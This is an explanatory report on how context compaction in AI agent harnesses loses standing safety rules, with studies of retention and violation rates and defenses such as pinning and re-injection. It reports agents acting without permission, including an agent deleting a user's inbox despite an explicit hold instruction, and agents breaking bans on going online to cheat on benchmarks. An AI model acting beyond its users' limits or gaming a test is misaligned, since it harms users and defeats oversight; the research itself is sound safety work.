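# Keeping safety instructions in force when an agent's context is compacted: pinning, re-injection and trained self-compaction

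## How a long agent run is compacted and where its instructions sit

A large language model stores nothing between calls, so any information it should use about the task has to be in the text it reads for each reply. This text, the context, has a maximum size called the context window, which is measured in tokens (a token is roughly four characters of English). An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a shell command or a web search, reads the result, and calls the next tool. Software called the harness assembles the context for each call and runs the tools.

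An agent's context keeps growing because each model call includes the whole conversation so far. Context windows have grown too. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, reads up to 400,000 tokens, and Anthropic's newer Claude models have a window of 1 million. Long runs can exceed even these limits. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report that a single run averages several hundred thousand tokens on each of two demanding benchmarks. Once a request no longer fits, the model provider rejects it and the session stalls, according to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, which describes the company's own agent harness.

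The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces older context with a shorter version, usually a written summary, and the run continues. A second reason to compact is that response quality falls as a conversation grows, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.

The text that compaction replaces includes instructions. Some of these are standing rules, which limit how the agent may act for the rest of the session, such as "ask before you delete anything". A summary can describe the state of the work well enough for the agent to continue but leave out such a rule.

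### One session, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a billing service to a new payments library and tells it never to run anything against the production database. The agent's context window holds 200,000 tokens. The harness puts its system prompt (the text that sets out how the agent should behave in every session) and the tool definitions first, followed by the developer's message. For the next two hours the agent reads files, edits them and runs tests, and nearly all of the context's growth comes from tool output. The developer's rule takes up ten or fifteen tokens.

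The harness compacts the context when it reaches a preset size. Salle and colleagues put the usual trigger at 90 to 95% of the window. Docker Agent defaults to 90%, as does Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Anthropic's *Compaction*, which documents the January 2026 version of the company's developer interface, gives the trigger as a number of tokens instead, with a default of 150,000 and a minimum of 50,000. Compaction starts below the window's limit because the model that writes the summary (the summarizer) must first read everything it is going to shorten.

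The harness now sends the summarizer the conversation and a request for a summary. The wording of that request varies, which could affect whether a standing rule makes it into the summary. The default prompt in Anthropic's January version lists "the state, next steps, learnings etc." and anything else helpful, but doesn't mention rules or constraints. Anthropic's *Context editing* gives a different default prompt, for compaction that runs in the developer's own code, which lists user-specified constraints among the things to include.

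The harness then discards the old history and opens a fresh context. In OpenCode, the open-source harness that Salle and colleagues used, the new context holds the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. In an example Anthropic published, a history of more than fifty exchanges, close to 100,000 tokens, shrinks to a single message of two or three thousand tokens, with headings for the task, the current state, discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. The summarizer's account of the user's original request replaces the user's own wording.

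Compaction removes old messages from the model's view, but they may well remain on disk. One method that Salle and colleagues tried writes the full history to a file before each compaction and gives the agent its location. But a rule in that file can't influence the agent's next action unless the agent opens the file.

The cycle repeats each time the agent's context fills again, and each repetition is a compaction round. The number of rounds in a run depends heavily on the threshold. In experiments by Salle and colleagues, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 rounds per run with compaction at 160,000 tokens, and two or fewer at 380,000 tokens.

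### The cycle as a formula

All of this fits on one line:

**next context = fixed text + summary(history) + recent turns**

The fixed text is whatever the harness reinserts every time, most importantly the system prompt. The recent turns are the last few exchanges, which only some harnesses carry over word for word. The summarizer condenses everything in between.

For more than one round it helps to number them. Write F for the fixed text, S(k) for the summary from round k, H(k) for the turns that have piled up since the previous round and that the harness does not carry over, and R(k) for those that it does. Then

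C(k+1) = F + S(k) + R(k), where S(k) = summary(S(k−1) + H(k))

and the plus sign just means placing one text after another. S(0) is empty.

A rule in F stays in the context word for word after every round. A rule in R is also kept for now, but the turn containing it will move into H in a later round. A rule that appears only in H or in an earlier summary survives only if the summarizer restates it in every round. If S(k−1) omits the rule and nobody has repeated it since, the summarizer in round k has nothing to copy it from. If a summarizer had an independent 90% chance of restating a rule in each round, the rule would have about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of surviving ten rounds. The 90% figure is hypothetical, and real losses may not be independent from round to round.

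### Variants of compaction

Most harnesses summarize by default, but the bluntest method drops the oldest turns without summarizing them, which leaves the summary term in the formula empty. Microsoft's *Compaction*, which documents a part of its Agent Framework that the company labels experimental, recommends this method as an emergency backstop. Any rule in an early user message is lost when that message is dropped.

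A gentler method clears old tool outputs. The harness replaces the result of a file read or search with a short placeholder and leaves the user's and model's messages in place. Anthropic's version starts at 100,000 tokens by default and keeps the three most recent tool results. This would preserve the developer's rule about the production database but remove a rule the agent had read in a project document.

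Some harnesses keep the first and last turns and thin out the middle. This in effect moves the opening message from H into F, so any rule in it is kept. Salle and colleagues note that an earlier comparison of summarizing with clearing tool outputs kept the original task prompt in context under both methods, so the task's rules could not be lost. Docker offers a similar option, a cap on the number of messages that never removes system or user messages.

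These methods can be combined. Microsoft's example pipeline collapses old tool results, then summarizes, then keeps only the last four user turns, and finally drops the oldest messages if the context is still too long. What happens to a given rule can therefore depend on how many of these steps the harness had to run.

### What the vendors offer in late 2026

Anthropic offers two forms of server-side compaction, both in beta. In the newer form, compaction on demand, the application decides when to request a summary and replaces the summarized messages with it. The application can keep the latest turns word for word. In the other form, the server compacts automatically when the input crosses a threshold. To keep recent turns in this form, the developer has the server pause after the summary and then reinserts those turns. The harness can also reinsert instructions during this pause, a use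 Anthropic mentions.

A developer can also write a custom summarization prompt, but it replaces the default completely, so it is easy to omit something the default covered. Anthropic's sample prompt is a single sentence about preserving "code snippets, variable names, and technical decisions". A harness that uses it loses the default's general request for helpful information and has no request to preserve rules.

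OpenAI likewise compacts at a threshold, on an explicit trigger, or through a separate endpoint. Compaction returns an encrypted item that people are not meant to read. OpenAI says the item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning", but an outsider can't check whether it still contains a standing rule.

OpenAI's server already carries some instructions across automatic compaction outside any summary. After compacting, it emits the latest settings for reasoning effort and output format as a separate item, and it saves the declarations of tools that the developer added mid-conversation. This covers settings with a defined format, but not prose instructions such as "never touch the production database".

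OpenAI is less clear about what its separate endpoint does with ordinary user messages, saying only that the compacted window can include items from the previous one. The documentation for Bifrost, a gateway that offers a compatible endpoint, describes the output as the original user messages plus the encrypted item. If OpenAI's endpoint behaves the same way, a rule in a user message would be kept verbatim, but a third party's description is weak evidence that it does.

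Microsoft's framework sorts messages into groups and always preserves the system messages. Its summarizing strategy for .NET also protects the four most recent non-system groups by default. A configured strategy works only for agents that hold their own history in memory. When a service manages the conversation, the developer has to accept how the service compacts it.

Both Microsoft and Docker advise developers to use a smaller, cheaper model as the summarizer. This makes financial sense because, as Docker points out, the summary call comes when the context is at its largest. But the model choosing which rules to restate may then be weaker than the one that has to follow them. Salle and colleagues found that some models also did worse on ordinary tasks. With summaries by the small Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 on a benchmark that involves replicating research papers,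 while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed within the margin of error.

### The channels by which a rule arrives

Whether a rule belongs to F, H or R depends mostly on its channel, the route by which it entered the context. Five channels matter.

| Channel | Example | Place in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator forbids purchases above a set amount | Fixed text |
| User message | "Don't touch the production database" | Recent turns at first, then history |
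| Instruction file | A project file with working rules for agents | Fixed text if the harness reloads the file after compaction, otherwise history |
| Memory entry | A note the agent saved in an earlier session | Fixed text if the harness loads it automatically, otherwise history |
| Tool output | A contribution policy the agent came across while reading a repository | Recent turns at first, then history, and first in line for clearing |

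User messages are probably the riskiest of the five, because people put their most specific prohibitions there and expect them to last. In one benchmark that Salle and colleagues used, the rules against cheating appear only in the first user message. After a compaction, they remain in the context only if the summary restates them.

Whether an instruction file stays intact through compaction depends on how it was loaded. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reloads most of what it loaded at startup, but rule files it picked up during the run are summarized with everything else. Anthropic also lets the model save information to memory files, and the model receives a warning to do so when the context nears the point at which old tool results are cleared. The model decides what is important enough to save, so this step doesn't protect a rule that it leaves out.

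### Retention and compliance

Retention and compliance are easy to confuse when describing what happens to a rule after compaction. Retention means that the context still states the rule, and compliance means that the agent follows it. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent breaks the rule.

An agent that has lost the rule about the production database won't necessarily break it. It may never have a reason to connect to the database, or may stay away out of general caution. An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context. Salle and colleagues measured lost rules and broken rules separately. They had a language model judge which rules were missing from each summary, and recorded whether the agent broke the rules in each run. In their runs, the cheating began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context.

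### Where is the master copy?

The master copy of a rule is the version from which the next context gets the rule's wording. Engineers have three main defenses against losing a rule, and the quickest way to tell them apart is by where the master copy is and who can change it.

With pinning, the harness holds the master copy of the rule and inserts it word for word into every new context as part of F, so the summarizer can't alter it. Whoever controls the harness's code and configuration can change the rule, but the agent ordinarily can't.

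Re-injection keeps the master copy of the instructions in a file on disk. After each compaction, the harness rereads the file and adds its text back to the context. This also gives exact wording, but the wording is that of the current file, which anyone with write access can change. That may include a coding agent with permission to edit the project directory.

In trained self-compaction, which OpenAI described for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model writes its own summaries, and developers train it on tasks that span compactions so that it learns what to include. If a rule exists only in the conversation, each new summary becomes the master copy of that rule for the next round, written by the same model the rule is supposed to restrain. Developers influence the wording through training, but they have no fixed text to fall back on if the model leaves the rule out.

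A single product can use pinning, re-injection and trained self-compaction at once. A model trained to compact its own context still has a system prompt, and its harness may also reload an instruction file. The master copy therefore has to be located separately for each rule. The operator's limit on purchases may be in the harness, the project's working rules in a file, and the developer's sentence about the production database only in the latest summary, which is the least durable of the three.

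## How often ordinary summaries lose safety rules

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw to her email inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. In an X post quoted by Fortune (2026), Yue described telling it to "confirm before acting" and then "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox". She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

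Yue blamed compaction in posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She said that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

The accounts differ on the damage. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives the number as "hundreds", in a summary marked as AI-generated. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only a reported attempt to delete emails.

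Yue reported first-hand that the agent acted without approval, but the cause she gave is her own diagnosis. Before the incident, she had deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's instruction files. She said she might have missed one, which could also have prompted the agent to act. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, later built a similar inbox and saw unapproved deletions in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and none before it. This makes Yue's explanation plausible, though a simulation can't show what happened in her inbox.

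### Violations after one compaction

A single incident doesn't show how often such failures happen. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the rate with ConstraintRot, a benchmark of nine scripted tasks. Each session states a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, continues with routine work, and then includes a request for something the rule forbids. The agent responds with a single tool call, and a program checks the call for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address in the recipient field.

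With the full conversation in context, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they did so in 30% of runs. When Chen left the rule out from the start, the rate was 47%, so compaction removed about two thirds of the rule's effect.

The benchmark's 1,323 episodes are split across seven conditions, including deliberate attacks and a defense, so the 30% comes from 189 runs, or 27 per model. Rates varied widely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of runs, GPT-5.4-mini in 41%, Qwen3.6-27B in 30%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4% and GLM-5.1 in none. DeepSeek did worse with a compacted rule than with no rule at all (37%), but that gap is only six runs and could be chance. There is stronger evidence for the overall effect. In a larger run with five of the models, compaction raised violations by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31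 to 43).

Two features of the design raise these rates. The forbidden request always comes after the compaction, but in real use it may never come. Chen also set a tight word limit on the summaries.

How a rule reached the agent mattered as much as which model was used. Chen delivered the same rules by different routes, using three models and five tasks, and compacted the context each time. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule came in a user message, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it arrived in a tool output. They didn't rise when the rule was in the system prompt.

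### Retention in long histories

Wang and colleagues measured retention directly with a test suite called CONPACT. They wrote 15 rules, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and added each one to the first user message of 50 long histories. They did this for ordinary chat, tool use and web research. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the compacted text still stated the rule, and its verdicts matched a human annotator's on all 50 summaries checked.

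The table shows the percentage of rules retained. The Anthropic prompt is the general default, which doesn't mention rules. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences. GPT-5.4-mini compacted histories of about 220,000 tokens, and the other compactors had histories of about 100,000.

| Compactor | Chat | Tool use | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
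| LLMLingua-2 (deletes low-value words) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic prompt | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 1.3 | 18.5 | 8.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 0.0 | 36.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 28.3 | 53.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 6.7 | 88.4 | 98.0 |

Wang and colleagues report an average retention of 17%, which matches the unweighted mean of these 24 results but is not the rate for any particular product. The two methods that write no summary retained almost nothing, the four set-ups with open-weight models averaged 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%. Under the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's retention was 98% in research but 6.7% in chat.

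The chat histories were an unusually hard test. Each one joined about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, so the summarizer had to recognize that a remark in the first conversation still applied after all the others. Few real sessions look like that. But joining conversations can't fully explain the lost rules, because the open-weight models retained at most 19.6% of the rules in the 100,000-token research histories, which each came from one continuous run.

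Wang and colleagues also tested rules they hadn't inserted, using 126 constraints from GitHub issues and runs in which coding agents had worked on those issues. The best compactor retained 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns retained 17.5%, far more than the same method retained in the other settings, probably because the agents sometimes repeated a constraint as they worked. This comparison did not include GPT-5.4-mini.

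The figure was much higher in real sessions. Salle and colleagues took 44 Claude Code sessions, each with at least one compaction, from SWE-chat, a dataset of developers working with coding agents. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied, then judged whether the next summary preserved each one. The summaries preserved 81%, or 75.5% according to a second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol.

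### Which rules go missing

The 81% average overstates how well summaries keep safety rules. More than a third of the constraints in SWE-chat were feature requirements, which describe what to build, and the summaries dropped only 6.2% of those. They dropped 35.9% of process instructions, such as "pause for review between phases", and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as "don't touch X". The samples are small (39 process instructions), and the second judge's results reversed the order of these two categories, but both loss rates were still well above average.

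Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task. An agent can continue without a prohibition, though not correctly. A lost feature requirement is also easier to recover than a lost prohibition, since the agent can often infer the requirement from the files it has already written, but an instruction to ask before committing code may exist only in the conversation.

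The CONPACT results are similar. Process rules scored near the bottom for most compactors, and rules about which actions the agent may take scored as low or lower in several settings. Preferences tended to score highest, but their top average was only 36%, from gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt.

Chen also divided rules by whether a model would be likely to follow them without being told. Five were arbitrary company policies, and violations of these rose by an average of 50 points after compaction. The increases were 67 points for a rule that emails must be in English, 62 for the ban on outside recipients, 43 each for a spending limit and a rule about where to send reports, and 33 for a rule about which region to deploy to.

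The other four were norms that models often uphold anyway, and violations rose by only 6 points on average. The rise was 14 points for deleting a production database, 10 for reading a secret key, and zero for both disclosing a customer's social security number and switching off audit logs.

The summaries may have lost the second group's rules too, despite its low figure, since a model trained to refuse such requests can do so without the rule in its context. A harness that drops most of its operator's own policies could therefore pass a safety test that covers only widely recognized harms. The developer's ban on touching the production database, from the example session, belongs partly to each group. Training may stop the agent from deleting the database, but probably won't stop it from running a harmless-looking query there.

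### Length, position and wording

Shorter summaries lose safety rules more often. When Chen cut the summary's word limit from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. For DeepSeek, violations rose from 20% to 65%. Fifteen words is far below anything a product would use, since Anthropic's published example of a summary is two or three thousand tokens long. The 300-word limit is more realistic, and 12% of summaries still lost the rule under it.

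Wang and colleagues varied the length of the history instead. In the tool-use setting, retention was as high as about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as they grew to 100,000, while the summaries hardly grew. At 100,000 tokens, the summaries averaged 182 times shorter than the original, and most were between 350 and 860 tokens long. Compacting earlier should therefore improve retention at each compaction, but it also means more compactions per session, and the experiment didn't measure which effect is larger.

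Whether a summary keeps a rule also depends on the rule's position. Summaries most often lose rules stated at the start, where people tend to put them. In the tool-use setting, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt retained 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle of the history and 80% from the last message before compaction. With histories half as long, the figures were 59%, 70% and 81%. The likely reason is the rule's distance from the request for a summary, which comes at the end of the history. Shortening the history brings an early rule much closer to that request but barely moves a late one.

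Users can make a summary a little more likely to keep a rule by changing how they word it. Wang and colleagues compared a plainly stated rule with one introduced by "This is an important constraint:". In the tool-use setting, the added phrase raised retention by gpt-oss-120b from 9.1% to 22.0% with the Anthropic prompt and from 24.4% to 38.3% with the Pi prompt. Adding "For the rest of this session" instead raised it to 18.5% and 36.3%. Using both phrases was hardly better than using one. Repeating the rule in several messages also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions, with no further gain after about thirty.

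### Asking the summarizer to keep the rules

Telling the summarizer to preserve rules can greatly improve retention, but summaries still omit many rules. When Wang and colleagues added such an instruction to the Anthropic prompt and reran the chat setting, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3. The prompt in the benchmark runs by Salle and colleagues also asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary still omitted about one of the task's three rules on average.

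In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) used the strictest prompt, which told the model to compress a text to a set length and keep every safety rule and procedural command verbatim. When the target was half the original length, Claude Sonnet 4.6, run through Claude Code's /compact command, kept 53% of the safety rules. GPT-5.4-nano kept 52%, GPT-5.4-mini 48% and Claude Opus 4.7 45%.

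Safety rules made up only about an eighth of the items in an annotated sample of the same kind of text, so lack of space doesn't explain their loss. In a related test on a larger sample, keeping only the first half of each text preserved 50% of the rules. The models may have done little better than that.

There are reasons to treat the 53% as approximate:

- Zerhoudi and colleagues trimmed each output to the target length before scoring it. A model that copied every rule but wrote too much would have lost whatever came last.
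- Their automatic test looked for key words from each rule. Human annotators, who noticed when a rule had lost an important qualifier, were stricter. For the method that keeps the first part of the text, they lowered the share of items preserved from 64% to 41%.
- The paper's limitations section gives a range of 19 to 42% for the four model families at the same compression, which doesn't match the 45 to 53% in its results.

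This study also used instruction files rather than conversations. Zerhoudi and colleagues compacted 20 agent configurations, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files, from public GitHub repositories. After compaction, Claude Code reloads the instruction files it read at startup, so their rules stay in the agent's context even if the summary drops half of them. The 53% therefore measures how well a model condenses a rule file, not the share of rules that a Claude Code user keeps. It is more relevant to harnesses that don't reload such files, or to the rule files that Claude Code picks up during a run and summarizes.

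### Other methods and existing frameworks

Replacing summaries with a simpler method can lead to more violations. Chen compared four compaction methods and found violations in 38% of runs when the harness dropped the oldest turns, 36% with a hierarchical method and 26% with an ordinary summary. Chen found no violations when the harness kept the first and last turns, because the rule was in the first turn. That method could still cut a rule that the user gave halfway through the session.

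Chen then repeated the test with components that developers use to build agents. With a summarizing step in LangGraph, an agent framework from LangChain, DeepSeek's violation rate rose from 0% to 65%. With the ready-made summarizer in LangMem, LangChain's memory library, it reached 95%. A component of Microsoft's AutoGen framework that keeps only the most recent messages removed the rule every time, and DeepSeek broke it in every run.

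Each of these figures comes from only 20 runs, so they're too imprecise to rank the frameworks. The most informative result is that GLM-5.1, which had no violations in the main test, broke the rule in 70% of runs with LangMem's summarizer. Evidently, a model that does well in one harness can do badly in another. A fourth test, with OpenAI's Agents SDK, had a 35% violation rate, but Chen supplied the summary, so the test doesn't measure OpenAI's own compaction.

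### After several rounds

Long sessions are compacted more than once, and the losses accumulate. When Chen tested repeated compaction, violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran five rounds on their instruction files, and the share of safety rules that Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept fell from 53% after the first round to 10% after the fifth.

That is a steep fall, but less steep than the first-round rate would predict. If every round kept 53% of the remaining rules, about 4% (0.53^5) would be left after five. Falling from 53% to 10% over four more rounds means keeping an average of about 66% per round. One likely reason is that the rules that survive the first round tend to be the easiest to keep, perhaps because they are short or forcefully worded. With only 20 configurations, some of the difference could also be chance. Either way, applying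 the first-round rate to later rounds can overstate the loss.

Repetition may not be the main cause of the fall, either, because five successive halvings would leave about 3% of the original text, and a single pass down to 10% of the length already reduced retention to 24%. A working agent's summary, by contrast, stays roughly the same size while new material arrives between rounds. The closest evidence for that case comes from benchmark runs by Salle and colleagues, where on average about one of three rules was missing at the first compaction and about two at the tenth.

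### Why 17% and 81% can both be true

The CONPACT and SWE-chat averages look contradictory, but the two studies differ in almost everything that affects retention.

| | CONPACT, 17% | SWE-chat, 81% |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 15 written by the researchers, unrelated to the task around them | 269 that users gave in the course of their own work |
| Text | Histories of 100,000 or 220,000 tokens, many joined from separate sessions | 44 real coding sessions |
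| Position | First user message | Anywhere before the compaction |
| Compactor | Mostly open-weight models, plus two methods that write no summary | Claude Code |
| Judge's standard | The rule must appear as a stated instruction | The summary may state the rule or clearly imply it |

The mix of rules accounts for part of the gap. Summaries almost always keep SWE-chat's feature requirements, and CONPACT has no similar rules. The SWE-chat rules closest to CONPACT's are process instructions and scope exclusions, and summaries kept about 64% of those. The choice of compactor accounts for more of the gap. GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger summarizer, averaged 50% on CONPACT, and comparing that with the 64% for similar rules narrows the gap from 64 points to about 14. The more lenient judge and the more coherent sessions could plausibly explain the rest.

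CONPACT's artificial set-up probably isn't the main reason for its low figures. No compactor retained more than 28.6% of the constraints from GitHub issues, even though those constraints and the histories around them were natural. Having a model summarize its own work doesn't seem to help much either. gpt-oss-120b produced the research histories, but with the Anthropic prompt it retained only 8.4% of the rules in them. These results suggest that the quality of the summarizer is the largest factor, though nobody has yet compared Claude Code's summaries with those of open-weight models on the same rules and text.

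For a prohibition that exists only in a user message, the most realistic baseline is the SWE-chat figure for scope exclusions, of which a little over a third are lost at the next compaction. A defense that cuts this loss to a few percent would be a clear improvement. The same defense would look far more impressive against CONPACT's open-weight summarizers, which lose about 90% of the rules without a defense.

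## How to tell that a lost rule caused a violation

A defense that keeps more rules in the context is useful only if the agent then breaks fewer of them. Salle and colleagues tested whether agents break dropped rules more often than kept ones on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild a program without copying the original or going online. In runs with no violation before the first compaction, they checked whether the agent broke any of the task's three rules between one compaction and the next. Agents broke a rule that the latest summary had dropped in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%), and one that it had kept in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the SWE-chat coding sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped constraints (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences could easily be chance (p = 0.33 and p = 0.28), and Salle and colleagues don't claim that losing a rule causes violations.

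Chen found a much wider gap. The agent never broke the rule in the 90 runs where a judge model found it in the compacted context, but broke it in 38% of the 315 runs where it was missing. The gap is wider partly because ConstraintRot always includes the forbidden request, while half of the dropped SWE-chat constraints never came up again. Even this gap is only a correlation, since a model that leaves rules out of its summaries may also follow rules less reliably.

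### Measuring retention and compliance separately

A model can comply fairly often even after compaction removes almost all of its rules, so measuring only compliance can make a compactor seem safer than it is. When Wang and colleagues compacted coding runs that contained constraints from GitHub issues, LLMLingua-2 kept 0.8% of the constraints. The model that read the result still chose the compliant option 80% of the time, perhaps because many of the constraints require what a careful programmer would do anyway.

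Checking whether the summary kept the rule can also mislead, because an agent may break a rule that it can read. In the simulated inbox, the summary lost the rule in 75 of 100 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those (37%). The agent also deleted email in 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept the rule.

The order of events also matters, since a summary can't cause a violation that came before it. Salle and colleagues traced violations on two ProgramBench tasks back to the first forbidden action. Claude Opus 4.6 had broken a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 violating runs, but GPT-5.4 had done so in only 1 of 11 and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of 10. Their general statement that cheating began before the first compaction fits only one of the three models. The GPT models mostly broke a rule after a summary had dropped it. This is only weak evidence that losing the rule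 caused the violation, because these models' summaries drop most rules at nearly every compaction, so almost any later violation would follow a dropped rule whatever its cause.

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes three ways a rule can stop governing an agent. For example, if an agent must not delete release files unless a verification step has succeeded, a summary might omit the rule, weaken it to a general note about verification, or keep the wording but attach it to different files. A judge that checks only whether the summary mentions the rule will catch the omission but may miss the other two.

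Santos-Grueiro also checked whether such failures led to unsafe behavior, and the model proposed no unsafe action in 90 trials.

### Why benchmark scores hide lost rules

Developers have tuned compaction mainly to preserve task performance, and a test that measures only performance will miss most rule loss. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens for agents running ProgramBench, PaperBench (replicating research papers) and PostTrainBench (training small language models for a target task). Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, did worse on PaperBench with early compaction, scoring 0.38 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 from 260,000 upward, but its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly flat.

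Those ProgramBench scores stayed flat even though the summaries dropped many of the rules. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries dropped an average of 0.51 of the task's three rules, GPT-5.4's dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex's dropped 2.73. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped all three in 80% of its compactions.

The agent can recover its goal and progress from files on disk, as with SWE-chat's feature requirements. It can't recover a ban on going online that way, and breaking the ban may raise its score, because it can download the original source code instead of writing the program itself. Salle and colleagues call benchmarks of this kind "compaction-friendly".

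Changing the compaction method also had an inconsistent effect on scores. At a threshold of 160,000 tokens, none of the alternatives beat an ordinary summary. Clearing old tool outputs made little difference on PaperBench. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before the summary cut GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't hurt the other two models. Having Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries cut GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to 0.18. Saving the full history to a file, which in principle loses nothing, lowered that model's score to about 0.24. On ProgramBench, no method made a significant difference to any model's score. With two runs per task and setting, and only three papers from PaperBench, these comparisons could miss modest effects. They also don't measure which method keeps the most rules.

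A simple correction is to score a run as zero if the agent broke a rule. Salle and colleagues did this for ProgramBench and PostTrainBench. Ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the task average however many compactions a run had, but corrected scores were 0.03 below average in runs with no compaction, 0.14 below in runs with four to seven, and 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more. This doesn't show that compaction caused the violations, because runs with more compactions are also longer and give the agent more time to cheat. Each point is also based on at most three violations per model.

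### The four conditions

Measuring the effect of a lost rule requires giving the agent the same request with four different contexts. The compliance figures below come from CONPACT's tool-use histories of about 100,000 tokens. For these figures, gpt-oss-120b both wrote the summaries, using the Anthropic prompt, and answered the test questions.

| Condition | What the agent reads | What it measures | Compliance |
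|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Full history without the rule | How often the agent complies anyway | 46.1% |
| Rule in full context | Full history with the rule | How well the agent follows the rule when nothing has been removed | 65.1% |
| Rule, then compaction | A summary of the history with the rule | What a user gets in practice | 58.5% |
| Rule restored | A summary of the history without the rule, followed by the rule itself | How well the agent follows a rule that is clearly in front of it | 98.3% |

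Testers need the full-context condition because agents also break rules in long contexts that nobody has compacted. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules near the start of a scripted debugging session. Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, although the ban was still in its context. Testers who compared a short conversation with a long, compacted one would wrongly attribute some of that decline to the summary.

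The long context should also contain realistic material. Gamage ran the same sessions with no added text, with descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, and with 20 filler descriptions of roughly the same length. In Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, the only two models that received all three versions, the content of the tool descriptions rather than their length accounted for 62 to 100% of the extra failures. Padding the full-context control with meaningless text could therefore make it too easy.

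The same sessions also show why a tester can't check a requirement in place of a prohibition. Mistral Large 3 kept including a required incident number in every response while it broke the ban on bullet points, so an operator who checked only for the number would have missed the violations.

### Effective retention

Wang and colleagues combine three of the four conditions into one number, effective retention. It is the share of the rule's possible effect on behavior that remains after compaction:

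**effective retention = (compacted − no rule) / (upper bound − no rule)**

The upper bound is compliance with the rule restored. With the figures from the table,

(58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 / 52.2 = 23.8%

The summaries preserved a little under a quarter of the compliance that the rule could have added. This is close to the ordinary retention rate of 18.5%, the share of the same summaries in which the judge found the rule. The raw compliance rate is much higher, at 58.5%, because each question has only two options and an agent that guessed would comply half the time.

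Effective retention depends heavily on the choice of upper bound. With compliance in the full, uncompacted context as the upper bound, it would be 12.4 / 19.0, or 65%, rather than 23.8%. Much of the shortfall in the lower figure was therefore not caused by the summary, because gpt-oss-120b often ignored an early rule in a long history even without compaction. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rule in the full context added barely one point (45.7% against 44.5% without it), while compliance after compaction was 59.8%, so compaction improved this model's behavior. The restored rule is still the better upper bound for testing a defense, since a defense is supposed to put the rule back in plain view.

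The measure also has a small upward bias. Keeping only the last five turns preserved none of the rules in the research histories, yet its effective retention there was 6.3%. The missing rules can't have produced that figure. The model may answer differently because the compacted text is much shorter than the full history used in the no-rule condition. A fifth condition, a summary of a history that never contained the rule, would correct for this. Wang and colleagues already make such summaries for their upper bound, so adding this condition would take little extra work. Until someone runs it, an effective retention of 5 or 8% is hard to tell from zero.

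The formula also works with violation rates if the subtractions are reversed. In Chen's main results, agents violated the rule in 47% of runs without it, 30% after compaction and none in full context. Using the full-context rate as the bound, this gives 17 / 47, or 36%. DeepSeek did worse with a compacted rule than with none, so its figure is negative (−59%), but a ratio based on a gap of six runs will vary widely.

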